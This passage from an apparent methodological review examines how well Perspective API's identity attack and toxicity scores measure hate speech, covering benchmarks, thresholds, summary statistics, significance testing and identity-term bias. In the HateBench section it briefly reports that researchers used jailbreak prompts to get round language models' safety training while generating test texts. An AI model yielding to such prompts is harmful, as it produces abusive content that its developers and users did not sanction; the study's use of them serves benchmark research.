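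The comparison also doesn't account for the choice of threshold. Jin and colleagues used 0.5, but the same threshold can be strict for one attribute and lenient for another. Toxicity might do better with a different threshold, though it seems unlikely to close the gap, since a threshold low enough to catch polite hate would also flag more swearing.

### HateBench

Shen and colleagues tested identity attack scores on longer texts. They asked six language models to say something good, neutral or bad about each of 34 identity groups, sometimes using jailbreak prompts, which are meant to get round a model's safety training. Three of the researchers labelled the results using the United Nations' definition of hate speech. After they removed refusals, 7,838 texts remained, 3,641 of them hateful.

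They ranked eight detectors by F1, a measure that combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is high only if precision and recall are both high. Shen and colleagues calculated F1 separately for the hateful texts and the others, then averaged the two. Identity attack came fourth with 0.821, close behind the top three, which scored 0.864, 0.852 and 0.825. Its precision was 77.4% and its recall was 86.7%.

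That precision depends on the share of hateful texts in the collection, which is 46% in HateBench. The published figures imply a false positive rate of about 22%. If this rate and the recall stayed the same in a collection where 5% of the texts were hateful, precision would fall to about 17%. The false positive rate would probably be lower on ordinary posts, because every text in HateBench is about an identity group. But many studies of hate also select posts that mention a group, so their false positive rate may be close to 22%.

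The score performed much better on texts by GPT-3.5 (F1 of 0.878) than on texts by GPT-4 (F1 of 0.621). Only 46.3% of GPT-4's non-hateful texts were labeled correctly, and about 390 were wrongly flagged as hateful. Since GPT-4 wrote only 321 hateful texts, more than half of the flagged GPT-4 texts must have been non-hateful.

Shen and colleagues attribute the drop partly to GPT-4's more varied and less natural wording, and partly to profanity, which appeared in 53% of GPT-4's non-hateful texts and 17% of GPT-3.5's. One GPT-4 text praises women's multitasking while swearing in nearly every clause. The jailbreak prompts probably caused much of the profanity, because they included instructions to swear constantly. The drop is therefore weak evidence that newer language models are harder to score in normal use.

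The finding that swearing does not raise identity attack scores may not hold for posts that also name a group. HateCheck's examples of harmless swearing are about lost keys and bad days, and none of them names a group. Röttger and colleagues left combinations of swearing and group names for later research. HateBench suggests that the two together can raise the score even in a compliment. A researcher comparing posts about two groups should therefore check whether one set contains more swearing.

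All eight detectors did worse on human writing than on most of the machine-written text. Shen and colleagues tested them on a separate collection of comments from YouTube, Reddit and Twitter, where identity attack's F1 fell to 0.679, the more relevant figure for studies of social media. This was still the second-highest score of the eight, behind the 0.742 of TweetHate, a detector trained on 13 collections of tweets.

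### Using several attributes together

Researchers can combine several attributes instead of choosing one. In a similar approach using human labels, Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020) broke hate speech into components, had people answer a graded question about each, and combined the answers into one continuous scale.

Kirchmair, Koban and Matthes (2026), in *Profiling digital hate*, applied the idea to Perspective API's scores. They worked with 4,000 English YouTube comments about the Israel-Hamas war, which people had labelled by hand. Their labels separate incivility, meaning a rude tone, from intolerance, meaning hostility to people because of the group they belong to. They then tested how well the API's attributes predicted each label, using generalized linear models. For a yes-or-no label, such a model usually has this form:

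log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *b*₀ + *b*₁ × identity attack + *b*₂ × insult + *b*₃ × profanity + …

Here *p* is the probability that a comment is intolerant, and each *b* is a weight fitted to the labelled comments. A large *b*₁ means that identity attack helps predict intolerance even when the other scores stay the same. Kirchmair and colleagues also fitted additive models, in which a score's effect can follow a curve, so a rise from 0.1 to 0.3 can matter more than a rise from 0.7 to 0.9.

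In real comments, identity attack strongly predicted intolerance, while insult and profanity indicated incivility, as their definitions would suggest. A combination of attributes may therefore distinguish intolerance from incivility, which a single toxicity score does not.

The combined scores classified comments somewhat less well than a recent deep learning model. Kirchmair and colleagues argue that the method makes up for this by being easier to understand and to use without technical training. A researcher can read the weights to see which attribute most affects a result, but still can't see how Perspective API produced the identity attack score itself.

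*Profiling Digital Hate* also suggests using the method to filter comments before people label them, which would spare the labellers some of the worst material. *Social Science Computer Review* published the paper online on 11 July 2026, less than six months before Perspective API closes. The weights come from comments on one topic on one platform, so a researcher studying another topic, such as hostility to disabled people, would need newly labelled comments to fit new weights.

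### The cost of a mismatched concept

Political scientists have used Perspective API to measure incivility among politicians. *Incivility or invalidity?* (Gervais, Dye and Chin, 2025), as reported by Hartmann and colleagues, compared the API's scores for tweets by members of the US Congress with human judgments of whether the tweets were uncivil. The best F1 at any threshold was 0.33.

If precision and recall were about equal at that threshold, two thirds of the flagged tweets were civil, and the program missed the same share of the uncivil ones. A study that used such flags to compare two parties would be comparing mostly civil tweets. The score may be low partly because uncivil tweets were rare, since F1 tends to fall with the base rate. But if a fifth of the tweets were uncivil, a program that flagged every tweet would also reach an F1 of 0.33, so the result is poor even allowing for their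 rarity.

The likely explanation is that politicians can be uncivil without being crude. Accusing an opponent of treason in formal language may break the norms of political debate, but a model trained on reader comments would not easily detect it as toxic. Changing the threshold cannot correct this, because the score ranks the tweets by a different quality from the one being studied. A study of hate speech that relied on toxicity scores could have the same problem.

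Hartmann and colleagues found that some researchers in the literature they reviewed used toxicity scores to measure toxic language, as Jigsaw intended. Others used identity attack scores as a proxy for hate speech and usually acknowledged that the two differ. In the most worrying studies, researchers asked about hate speech, incivility or the safety of language models but measured toxicity, without mentioning the difference.

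### When a proxy is good enough

Defenders of these scores can reply that social scientists rarely measure exactly what they want to know. A proxy can still be useful if the researcher explains how it differs from the concept it stands for and tests whether the difference matters.

Some studies have tried to check whether Perspective API's scores are valid for their purposes. *Incivility Appendix*, a supplement to a study of Question Period in Canada's parliament, acknowledges that the tool was designed for online discussions and that readers may doubt its use on political speeches. It includes a section on whether the toxicity score is valid for such speeches.

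In *Correlating Self-Report and Trace Data Measures of Incivility*, Hopp, Vargo and colleagues (2020) compared how often people said they were uncivil in online political discussions with the Perspective API scores of their posts. People who reported more incivility also tended to write posts that the service scored as uncivil. Two of the four authors had co-written Jigsaw's early research on bias in its models, so the test was not fully independent. People may also misjudge or understate their own rudeness, although that would more likely weaken the relationship than create it.

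This result is compatible with Gervais, Dye and Chin's. Scores can be wrong for many single tweets and still distinguish habitually rude people from polite ones, because random errors partly cancel out over many posts. Ranking people or forums may therefore require less accuracy than labelling each post. This holds only if the errors are random. If a forum's members often quote hateful remarks to condemn them, collecting more of their posts will not reduce the error.

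There is a reasonable case for using identity attack as a proxy for hate speech. It outperformed toxicity for every group that Jin and colleagues tested, and it tracked intolerance in hand-labelled comments. But its F1 ranged from 0.621 to 0.885 across the text sources in HateBench, so researchers can't rely only on a good result from someone else's texts. They need to state their definition of hate speech, label a random sample from each set of posts by that definition, and report how often the score agrees with the labels in each set.

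## Comparing groups of posts by their scores

To compare two groups of posts, a researcher selects or labels the posts, scores each one, summarizes each group's scores, and tests whether the difference could be due to chance. For example, someone who suspects that one football forum is more hostile to migrants than another might draw 5,000 random posts from each and find average identity attack scores of 0.21 and 0.17. The meaning of that gap depends on how the researcher chose the posts, which summary they used, and what besides hate could raise the scores.

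The researcher also has to decide whether to count each post or each person as one observation. Averaging over posts gives the most weight to the people who post most. Averaging each person's scores first, and then averaging across people, gives someone with 3,000 posts the same weight as someone with three. The two results can differ because a few prolific users can fill a forum with hateful posts even if its typical member never writes one.

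### Five ways to summarize the scores

- The mean is the sum of the scores divided by the number of posts. Researchers usually report the difference between two means.
- The median is the middle score when the posts are in order. Extreme posts barely affect it, which is a drawback when only a small minority of posts is hateful.
- The full distribution shows how many posts fall at each score, usually as a histogram.
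- The share above a threshold is the percentage of posts that count as identity attacks at, say, 0.7.
- The AUC of two groups is the chance that a random post from one scores higher than a random post from the other, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 means that neither group tends to score higher.

Different summaries of the scores can give different answers about the same posts. If every post in group A scores 0.42, while half the posts in group B score 0.80 and half score 0.04, both groups have a mean of 0.42, but only group B has posts that score above a threshold of 0.7.

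| Summary | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Median | 0.42 | 0.42 (midway between the two middle scores) |
| Share above 0.4 | 100% | 50% |
| Share above 0.5 | 0% | 50% |
| Share above 0.7 | 0% | 50% |

The AUC is 0.5, because a post from B has an even chance of scoring higher than a post from A. The groups look alike by mean, median and AUC, though A might be a forum of mildly heated arguments and B one where half the posts are openly hostile. The difference shows only in the distribution and the shares of posts above a threshold, so any comparison of means should include a histogram of each group's scores.

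A mean score of 0.42 doesn't mean that 42% of the posts are hateful, because researchers can't assume that the scores are calibrated for their collection. The share of posts above a threshold can also differ from the true share of hateful posts, because it includes non-hateful posts that score above the threshold and leaves out hateful posts that score below it.

### Choosing a threshold

In the example, group A looks worse at a threshold of 0.4 and group B looks worse at 0.5. A researcher who chooses the threshold after seeing the scores can therefore get either result. It is better to fix one threshold beforehand, ideally using a labelled sample, and to report how the result changes at other thresholds.

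Published studies differ in which attributes they count as well as in the threshold they use. *Digital Guardians* (2025), a test on reader comments from German online newspapers, cites a recommended threshold of 0.7 to 0.9 for research. It counts a comment as hate speech if any of the six main attributes passes the threshold. This rule covers much more than identity attack, since a comment that only contains swearing can count.

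The rule for combining posts' scores also affects the comparison. *When Technically Plausible Advice Is Unsafe* records whether a Reddit thread contains at least one comment scoring above 0.5. This is a sensible measure of what a person asking for help might encounter, but longer threads have more chances of a false alarm, as do long posts when a researcher splits them into pieces and takes the highest score. Comparing two forums this way would therefore partly measure which one has longer threads.

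### Significance and size

A significance test asks how often chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the observed one. For two means, the test divides the difference by its standard error:

standard error = √(*s*₁²/*n*₁ + *s*₂²/*n*₂)

Here *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the standard deviations of the scores in the two groups, and *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of posts. The standard error shrinks as the groups grow, so in a large enough collection almost any difference becomes statistically significant.

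Suppose each group has 500,000 posts and a standard deviation of 0.15. The standard error of the difference between their means is then 0.0003. A difference of 0.001 is more than three standard errors, and chance alone would produce one that large in only about one in a thousand studies. But the difference is trivial, because if the scores follow a roughly bell-shaped curve, a random post from the higher-scoring group outscores one from the other group only about 50.2% of the time (an AUC of 0.502).

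The calculation also assumes that the posts are independent, but posts by the same person or copies of the same text are not. A million posts by 2,000 people therefore contain less information than a million posts by a million people. Researchers should report the size of the difference with a confidence interval that accounts for repeated authors.

### Testing the score and using the score

Researchers compare scores for two purposes that are easy to confuse. Some test the score itself by having people label posts as hateful or not, then checking whether the hateful posts score higher. Others use the score to study unlabeled posts from different forums, parties or periods, and treat a higher score as a sign of more hate.

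A score that separates hateful posts from harmless ones can still mislead when used to compare groups of posts. Suppose hateful posts average 0.60 in both a religious forum and a gardening forum. Harmless posts average 0.25 in the religious forum, because they often name religious groups, and 0.15 in the gardening forum. If 1% of the religious forum's posts and 3% of the gardening forum's posts are hateful, the overall averages are about 0.25 and 0.16, so the gardening forum has the lower average despite having three times the rate of hateful posts.

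A comparison is circular if the researcher uses Perspective API both to pick out the hateful posts and to show that they score higher. The hateful posts will then score higher even if the scores are random numbers. For example, if random scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the researcher labels everything above 0.7 as hateful, the "hateful" posts will average 0.85 and the rest 0.35, and the AUC will be a perfect 1.

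Milder versions are harder to spot:

- A researcher selects posts by their toxicity scores and compares their identity attack scores. The two attributes tend to rise together, so much of the difference comes from the selection.
- A researcher uses the scores to decide which posts people will label, as Kirchmair and colleagues suggest doing to spare labellers. The labels are genuine, but hateful posts with low scores never reach the labellers. If the researcher then tests the score on these labels, its recall will look too high.
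- A researcher collects hateful posts by searching for slurs and compares them with random posts. The score may react to the slurs whatever their authors meant. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026), which examined 100 texts for each of several slurs, no text containing the n-word had an identity attack score below 0.40.

To avoid all of these, a researcher can draw posts at random and have people label them without seeing the scores.

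### The variance analyses of 2021

Two early tests against human labels used analysis of variance, which divides the variation in an outcome among its possible predictors. For *Hate Speech Detection in Clubhouse* (2021), Mansourifar, Shi and colleagues recorded more than 50 hours of talk about the Israel-Palestine conflict in five rooms of Clubhouse, an audio chat app. Software transcribed the recordings into more than 11,000 sentences. Two annotators labelled 468 of them, 122 as hate speech and 346 as normal.

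The researchers then used nine scores, including toxicity and identity attack, to predict the labels. For each score they calculated *F*, the variation in the labels credited to that score divided by the average leftover variation. A score that didn't help predict the labels would have an *F* of around 1. Identity attack had an *F* of 149, and toxicity had an *F* of 1,088.

Toxicity is credited with 63% of the variation in the labels and identity attack with another 9%, but this doesn't mean that toxicity detects hate speech seven times as well. The software seems to have credited each score only with what it adds to the scores listed before it. When scores overlap, this is normally the only method that makes the variation credited to each score and the leftover variation add up to the total, as they do here. Toxicity was listed first, so it was credited with all the variation that it and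 identity attack both explain. In the opposite order, identity attack might have looked much stronger.

The labels are also questionable. One of the published examples of hate speech is a broken-off sentence about "the Israeli people" that ends with a complaint about a bad connection. Mansourifar and colleagues don't explain how they chose 468 sentences from 11,000. If the scores influenced that choice, the selection would have made the scores look better.

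In *Statistical Analysis of Perspective Scores on Hate Speech Detection*, Mansourifar, Alsagheer and colleagues (2021) repeated the analysis on tweets about Black Lives Matter. The identity attack score had an *F* of 6.79 and a *p*-value of 0.0095, which most researchers would call significant. But it accounted for only about 1.3% of the variation in the labels, and all nine scores together accounted for 16%. The dataset contains 9,165 tweets, but the degrees of freedom in the published table imply that the analysis covered only about 450. A second table, for a different collection of tweets, has the same *F* values, apparently because of a copying error, so it adds no evidence.

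Both analyses are mainly of historical interest. They found a relationship between identity attack scores and human labels, but they reported no average score for either group, and an *F* value doesn't show which group scored higher. We can also learn little from them about ordinary posts, because hate speech made up 26% of the Clubhouse sentences and a third of the Black Lives Matter dataset.

### A representative day on Twitter

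Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) ran a much stronger test in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*. They started with all 375 million public tweets posted in one 24-hour period in September 2022. They left out retweets and sampled tweets in eight languages and, separately, from four countries where English dominates on the platform. For each language and country, they drew 30,000 tweets at random and another 15,000 weighted toward tweets with likes, replies or shares, for a total of 540,000.

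Three native or near-native speakers labelled each tweet as hateful, offensive or neutral. Hateful tweets were those that attacked a protected group or incited violence against it, a definition in line with Twitter's policy at the time. Offensive tweets were abusive or profane but didn't target such a group. The annotators agreed only moderately, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.50, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The first author then reviewed every tweet that at least one annotator had called hateful. The sampled tweets were chosen and labelled without a classifier, so the test isn't circular.

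The researchers tested rankings only on the random samples. Across the eight languages, these samples contain 240,000 tweets, of which 706 are hateful. This base rate of 0.29% is far below that of any test set discussed so far.

Tonneau and colleagues used average precision to compare identity attack scores with widely used open hate speech classifiers. To calculate it, a researcher sorts the tweets from highest to lowest score, finds the precision at each hateful tweet (the share of tweets up to that point that are hateful), and averages the results. A perfect ranking gives 1, and a random one gives roughly the share of all tweets that are hateful, here 0.003. Identity attack scores had the highest average precision in all eight languages, with a mean of about 0.15. That is about 50 times the random baseline but far below 1, and results varied widely between languages.

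About half of the hateful tweets were in the top 3.2% of scores. In a typical set of 100,000 tweets, 290 are hateful. The 3,200 highest-scoring tweets include about 145 of these and more than 3,000 that aren't hateful. Precision in this group is therefore below 5%, although hateful tweets are about 16 times as common there as in the whole set.

Tonneau and colleagues found no threshold with both high precision and high recall in any language. GPT-5.1, an older OpenAI language model, reached high recall only at very low precision on the same task.

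Many of the false alarms were tweets that were offensive but not hateful, which made up 38% of the top 0.5% of tweets on average. Others were tweets that quoted or mentioned hate, or whose meaning depended on context or spelling. In HateCheck, the identity attack score almost never flagged harmless swearing, but real offensive tweets are often aggressive towards someone. They are also much more common than hateful tweets, so a small error rate is enough to put many of them at the top of the ranking.

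For moderators, such a ranking is useful. They can start at the top and remove what they judge to be hateful, and they will find far more of it than by reading at random. A researcher who compares flagged shares has nobody to remove the false alarms. With recall *r*, false positive rate *f* and base rate *b*:

flagged share = *rb* + *f*(1 − *b*)

At the threshold that flags the top 3.2% of tweets, recall is about 50% and the false positive rate is about 3.1%. If a second group contained twice as much hate, 0.58% instead of 0.29%, and the error rates stayed the same, the flagged share would rise only from 3.20% to 3.34%. A small rise in the false positive rate, from 3.06% to 3.20%, would produce the same change with no extra hate. A researcher who knows both error rates for each group can use the formula to estimate the true base rates, but when hate is this rare, even tiny errors in the false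 positive rate would make the estimates unreliable.

Tonneau and colleagues' data show how much the share of flagged posts can differ from the actual share of hateful posts. To study account suspensions, they looked at the other tweets that labelled users posted on the same day. They flagged these tweets using a separate identity attack threshold for each language, except German, for which they used another model.

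| Label of the user's sampled tweet | Users | Average share of other tweets flagged as hate |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 4,602 | 11% |
| Hateful | 902 | 27% |
| Scam or adult content | 3,770 | 28% |

As expected, users with a hateful tweet had a larger share of their other tweets flagged than neutral users did. But the 11% flagged for neutral users is nearly 40 times the base rate of hateful tweets. The neutral users aren't a random sample of Twitter, since the researchers matched them to the other users by language, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap. The result for scam and adult content is more surprising. People who post scams or pornography may be as hateful as people who post hate speech, but it seems more likely that sexual or crude language raises their scores. Comparing only the shares of flagged tweets can't show which explanation is right.

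### Two comparisons without hate labels

Most researchers who compare groups don't have half a million labels. In *Israel-Hamas War on X*, Elmas, Silva and colleagues (2026) studied 4.5 million tweets about the war, nearly all from October to December 2023, with no human hate labels. They identified 11 groups, 541 accounts in total, whose members repeatedly retweeted the same accounts or posted nearly identical text. They then scored the tweets on Perspective's six main attributes, averaged the scores for each user, and compared each group with all the other users, without using a threshold.

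The researchers chose the group names used below. The Khamenei group, for instance, mostly retweeted accounts associated with Ali Khamenei, Iran's Supreme Leader at the time.

| Group | Median identity attack score per user | Significantly above other users? |
|---|---|---|
| HuT | 0.328 | Yes |
| SoftWarNews | 0.288 | Yes |
| Hospital | 0.269 | No |
| Khamenei | 0.238 | Yes |
| All other users | 0.215 | – |
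| Ahmadiyya | 0.142 | No |

The Hospital group's score exceeds the baseline by more than twice as much as the Khamenei group's, but only the Khamenei group's is significantly higher than that of other users. This is because the Khamenei group, the largest of the 11 groups, has at least 143 members, while the Hospital group has between 6 and 11. Elmas and colleagues rightly warn that a lack of significance in the smallest groups doesn't mean there is no difference.

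The Ahmadiyya group's median is further below the baseline than the Khamenei group's is above it. Elmas and colleagues used one-sided tests, which can detect only higher scores, so the Ahmadiyya group could not have produced a significant result. They also ran 66 tests, one for each combination of group and attribute, so they required a *p*-value below 0.05/66, or about 0.0008, to limit false positives.

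They report an effect size only for toxicity. It is the rank-biserial correlation, which converts easily to AUC:

AUC = (1 + rank-biserial correlation) / 2

For the Khamenei group, the correlation is 0.102, so the AUC is 0.55. This means a randomly chosen member has a higher toxicity score than a randomly chosen outside user about 55% of the time. The difference is statistically significant but small. For the HuT group, the AUC is 0.73, which is a substantial difference.

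Even the significant results call for caution. The test assumes that users are independent, but Elmas and colleagues selected these users because they spread the same material. If 100 accounts retweet the same five posts, the test counts 100 observations, though there are only five texts to score. The dataset also excludes tweets with racist or derogatory keywords, so some of the most obvious hate is missing from every group. The SoftWarNews group poses a further problem because it tweets mainly in Indonesian and Perspective's accuracy varies by language.

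The baseline of 0.215 also shows why an average score isn't a prevalence. If it were, about a fifth of a typical user's tweets would be identity attacks. Tweets about a war are no doubt more hateful than average, but Tonneau and colleagues found hate in about 3 of every 1,000 ordinary tweets. The study supports the claim that some of these groups shared higher-scoring text, but that text may not have been more hateful. For example, the Khamenei group's recurring posts call the enemy "evil, malicious, brutal, and bloodthirsty", and whether that is hate speech depends on whether the enemy is an army, a government or a people.

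*Grievance Politics vs. Policy Debates* (Wang, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2026) compared Truth Social, the social network Donald Trump founded, with three conservative Reddit forums from February to October 2022. The larger of its Truth Social datasets has 476,119 posts by 2,695 users, and the largest Reddit forum has 498,720 posts by 65,917 users. Truth Social users therefore averaged 177 posts each, compared with fewer than eight in the Reddit forum. To keep a few busy accounts from dominating the result, the researchers drew 4,000 observations from each source and fitted a regression that allows for differences between users.

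They reported average scores for five attributes, including identity attack, on posts that a classifier had identified as political. As a check, they set every score of 0.5 or below to zero and found the same differences between sources. This would have exposed a case like groups A and B above, whose averages would become 0 and 0.40. Toxicity was higher on Reddit. Identity attacks were rare, with little difference between the platforms.

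Wang and colleagues had no human hate labels. They acknowledge that Perspective API is biased, but argue that the comparison remains valid because they applied the same classifier everywhere, so "any systematic bias is shared across platforms". Many studies rely on this argument. It holds if the bias adds the same amount to every post's score, or if both groups contain the same mixture of posts.

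In their own data, the mixture of posts seems to have differed between the platforms. In a sample with equal numbers of posts from each of the five sources, the average Reddit forum supplied 27% of the posts about racial politics and the average Truth Social dataset 9%. If a post about race gets a higher identity attack score merely for naming a racial group, this bias raises Reddit's average about three times as much as Truth Social's. The similar scores could then hide a real difference between the platforms.

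## Bias from the mention of identity groups

A text can get a higher score merely because it names a group. For example, "I had lunch with a Muslim friend" may score higher than "I had lunch with a friend", though neither attacks anyone. Identity-term bias is the change in score caused by naming a group when the rest of the text stays the same. It can distort any comparison between sets of posts that mention groups at different rates or mention different groups.

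Most of the evidence on this bias concerns Perspective API's toxicity score, which journalists and Jigsaw's own researchers began testing in 2017. The main tests of the identity attack score are HateCheck (2020) and a 2024 experiment by Jin and colleagues. Jigsaw trained both scores on similar comments, so they are likely to share biases, but the size of a bias may differ between them.

### The 2017 tests

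In 2017 Wired published a map of America's internet trolls. It was based on 92 million comments posted through Disqus, a comment system that many websites share, and Disqus had used Perspective API to decide which comments were toxic. Vermont had the most toxic commenters of any state. Jessamyn West, a librarian there, wondered what the service considered toxic and typed in short descriptions of people. Engadget's *Google's comment-ranking system will be a hit with the alt-right* (2017) reported the results and added tests of its own. Jiang and Vosoughi (2020), in *Not Judging a User by Their Cover*, list toxicity scores from August 2017 for sentences that begin with "I am a" and end with "man" or "woman":

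| Words added before the noun | Score with "man" | Score with "woman" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 0.42 |
| gay | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| white | 0.66 | 0.77 |
| black | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| gay black | 0.82 | 0.87 |

None of these sentences is rude. "White" also raised the score a lot, so the problem wasn't limited to minorities. The effects of these words aren't additive. Adding "gay" raised the score of "I am a man" by 0.37 but that of "I am a black man" by only 0.02.

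The service also made the opposite mistake and scored an insult too low. According to a news article archived by the AI Incident Database, it gave a toxicity score of only 4% to "women are not as smart as men", which is insulting but politely worded.

Engadget suspected that Wired's map of Perspective API scores showed where people discussed race, LGBTQ identity and health care rather than where they were abusive, but it had no labelled comments to test this. Jigsaw told Engadget that the API was "still a work in progress" and that it expected false positives. Wired had compared places without checking what raised their scores, and a researcher who compares two forums can make the same mistake.

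### How a group name becomes a sign of abuse

Jigsaw's researchers traced the problem to the training data. Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, studied a toxicity model trained on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's talk pages. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. These two figures and the overall share of toxic comments, about 9.6% in the test sample, give a rough estimate of how often a comment containing the word was toxic:

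toxic share with the word = overall toxic share × (word's frequency in toxic comments / word's frequency in all comments)

For "gay", this is 9.6% × 3/0.5, or about 58%. The same calculation gives very different results for other words:

| Word | Frequency in toxic comments | Frequency in all comments | Estimated toxic share of comments with the word |
|---|---|---|---|
| gay | 3% | 0.5% | 58% |
| homosexual | 0.8% | 0.2% | 38% |
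| muslim | 0.2% | 0.1% | 19% |
| white | 0.9% | 0.7% | 12% |
| black | 0.7% | 0.6% | 11% |
| heterosexual | 0.02% | 0.03% | 6% |

Training adjusts a model until its outputs fit the labels as well as possible. If most training comments containing "gay" are toxic, the model makes fewer errors on them by treating the word as a sign of toxicity. Distinguishing insults from neutral uses would reduce errors further, but the model needs many neutral examples to learn the difference. Dixon and colleagues point out that their models could take context into account. The training comments contained too few neutral uses for the models to learn to do so, and the models gave high scores to sentences like "I am a gay man."

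This bias can arise even if the raters make no mistakes. Google's *Pinpointing the Bias*, part of a machine learning course, reports that Jigsaw checked the labels of comments naming identity groups and found them correct. It also says that most comments naming a race, religion or gender were toxic. The Wikipedia figures don't support this for words such as "black", "white" and "muslim", so Google may be describing a different collection of comments.

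Word counts don't fully explain the 2017 scores. "Black" was only slightly more common in toxic Wikipedia comments than in others, yet "I am a black man" scored much higher than "I am a gay man". One possible reason is that the public service was also trained on other comments. Another is that toxic comments tend to be short, so a five-word sentence that names a group resembles them in both length and wording. ConceptNet's *You weren't supposed to actually implement it, Google* attributes the bias to word vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent words and are learned from large amounts of ordinary text. In widely used sets of vectors, terms for black people, Mexicans and Islam have negative associations, which a toxicity model built on those vectors could inherit before it is trained on any labelled comments.

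The same process should affect identity attack scores, perhaps more strongly. People can hardly attack someone's identity without referring to it, so a group name is an even better clue to an identity attack than to toxicity in general. This justifies some increase in the score. For example, if 10% of comments name a group, and 1% of comments are identity attacks, all of which name a group, then a comment that names a group has a 10% chance of being an attack, compared with 0% for other comments. The increase is an error when the rest of the text shows that the comment is harmless.

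### Jigsaw's remedy

Dixon and colleagues tried to correct the imbalance by adding harmless examples of the affected words. They took 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles, which are rarely toxic (99.5% of the 1,000 passages they checked were harmless). For each word, they added enough passages to bring the toxic share of comments containing it down to the collection's average, separately for short and long comments. As a control, they trained another version of the model with 4,620 random Wikipedia passages.

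They tested the models on 77,000 sentences made from templates such as "I am a [group] person, ask me anything" and "I hate all [group]". Half the sentences were toxic. For each identity term *t*, they compared the false positive rate for sentences containing it (FPR*ₜ*) with the rate for all sentences (FPR), and then added up the differences:

false positive equality difference = Σ |FPR − FPR*ₜ*|

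The sum is zero if the model flags harmless sentences at the same rate whichever group they name. It fell by 29% with the targeted passages and rose by 5% with the random ones, so the improvement came from the choice of passages. The model's rate of missing toxic sentences also became more even across terms.

The remedy barely reduced general accuracy. On ordinary Wikipedia comments, the model's average AUC was 0.960 before and 0.959 after. Since the two versions have almost the same overall AUC, one can learn very little about identity-term bias from that measure. Jigsaw describes a related finding that small models trained to imitate large ones often have hidden drawbacks, especially identity-based bias.

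The method is limited because the researchers chose 51 identity terms by hand, and adding harmless examples that contain "lesbian" does little to reduce bias for a word that isn't on the list.

### Three ways to test for the bias

The equality difference depends on the threshold. Jigsaw's team had also proposed a measure that doesn't, but it proved unreliable when some groups had a larger share of toxic comments than others. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, replaced it with three versions of AUC. They divided the test comments into those that mention a particular group and the rest, which they called the background. Each version compares a different pair of sets:

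| Measure | Toxic comments | Harmless comments | What a low value reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subgroup AUC | Mention the group | Mention the group | The model can't distinguish toxic from harmless comments about the group |
| BPSN AUC (background positive, subgroup negative) | Background | Mention the group | Harmless comments about the group outscore toxic background comments, which leads to false positives |
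| BNSP AUC (background negative, subgroup positive) | Mention the group | Background | Toxic comments about the group score below harmless background comments, which leads to missed abuse |

A researcher with hate labels can run the same three tests on identity attack scores by putting "hateful" in place of "toxic".

Borkan and colleagues compared the first public version of the toxicity model with the sixth, which Jigsaw had trained with added harmless examples. On the template sentences, subgroup AUC was at least 0.98 for every term they reported, even in the first version, so the model could distinguish "I hate all gay people" from "I am gay". But BPSN AUC for "homosexual" was 0.43, so a harmless sentence with that word outscored a toxic background sentence more than half the time.

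They also measured how often a harmless sentence about a group scores higher than a harmless background sentence. Without bias, this would happen 50% of the time. Their measure, the negative average equality gap, is this probability minus 0.5.

| Term | BPSN AUC, version 1 | BPSN AUC, version 6 | Harmless sentence with the term scores higher, version 1 | Harmless sentence with the term scores higher, version 6 |
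|---|---|---|---|---|
| homosexual | 0.43 | 0.91 | 100% | 95% |
| gay | 0.57 | 0.84 | 98% | 97% |
| lesbian | 0.67 | 0.98 | 97% | 91% |
| transgender | 0.93 | 0.99 | 91% | 82% |
| black | 0.99 | 1.00 | 76% | 82% |

Jigsaw had solved much of the problem as measured by BPSN AUC. Harmless sentences about gay people now usually scored below toxic ones, which is what moderators need. But they still scored above nearly all other harmless sentences, and harmless sentences with the word "black" became more likely to do so. Researchers who compare groups by their average scores include every harmless post, so the last two columns matter more to them than the improvement in BPSN AUC.

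A model can get a perfect score on all three AUC tests and still distort average scores. If harmless posts score 0.4 when they name a group and 0.1 when they don't, and all toxic posts score above 0.8, every AUC is 1, yet harmless posts that name a group average 0.3 higher than those that don't.

On real comments from the Civil Comments collection, the bias was larger and varied more between groups than on the template sentences. Overall, 8% of the comments were toxic, compared with 28% of those that mentioned homosexuality, 21% of those that mentioned transgender people and 14% of those that mentioned women. The sixth version improved mainly on comments under 100 characters, where Jigsaw had added the most harmless text, and results across comments of all lengths changed little. Results didn't improve on short comments about black and Asian people, groups for which Jigsaw had added no harmless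 examples.

### Later audits

Google acknowledged in a July 2018 blog post, *Fairness matters* (Hutchinson, 2018), that the model might misread positive uses of "gay", "lesbian" or "transgender" as negative. Hutchinson blamed a lack of diversity in the training data.

Two audits from 2020 found smaller but persistent differences in toxicity scores. AlgorithmWatch's *Automated moderation tool from Google rates People of Color and gays as "toxic"* tested 198 phrases in English, French and German. "As a Black woman, I agree with the previous comment" scored 0.32, while the same sentence with "French man" scored 0.03. Neither score would cross a usual threshold, so a study that counts flagged posts would treat the two sentences alike, but in a study that averages scores, the first would add about ten times as much to the average as the second.

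Jiang and Vosoughi retested the service and found clear improvements on the well-known sentences from 2017, but continuing errors on ordinary tweets. By then, swearing had the strongest influence on the toxicity score. "Stay the fuck at home! Hahah" scored 0.95, while a tweet calling immigrants "INVADERS" scored 0.47. Jigsaw knew about the 2017 sentences, so a good result on "I am a gay black woman" doesn't prove that the general problem is gone.

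Jigsaw tested the later multilingual toxicity model with Borkan and colleagues' three measures on about two million template sentences in 12 languages. *A New Generation of Perspective API* (2022) reports that most values were above 0.7, but BPSN AUC was 0.5 or lower, no better than chance, for the Korean and Japanese words for "homosexual". The researchers concluded that the model needed further work to remove bias.

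The identity attack score has no comparable record of successive versions. This bias clearly affected the score in December 2020, when nearly half of HateCheck's positive statements about groups scored above 0.5. Nobody seems to have published the same test on a later version, so it's unclear how much Jigsaw's changes helped.

### Terms for disability

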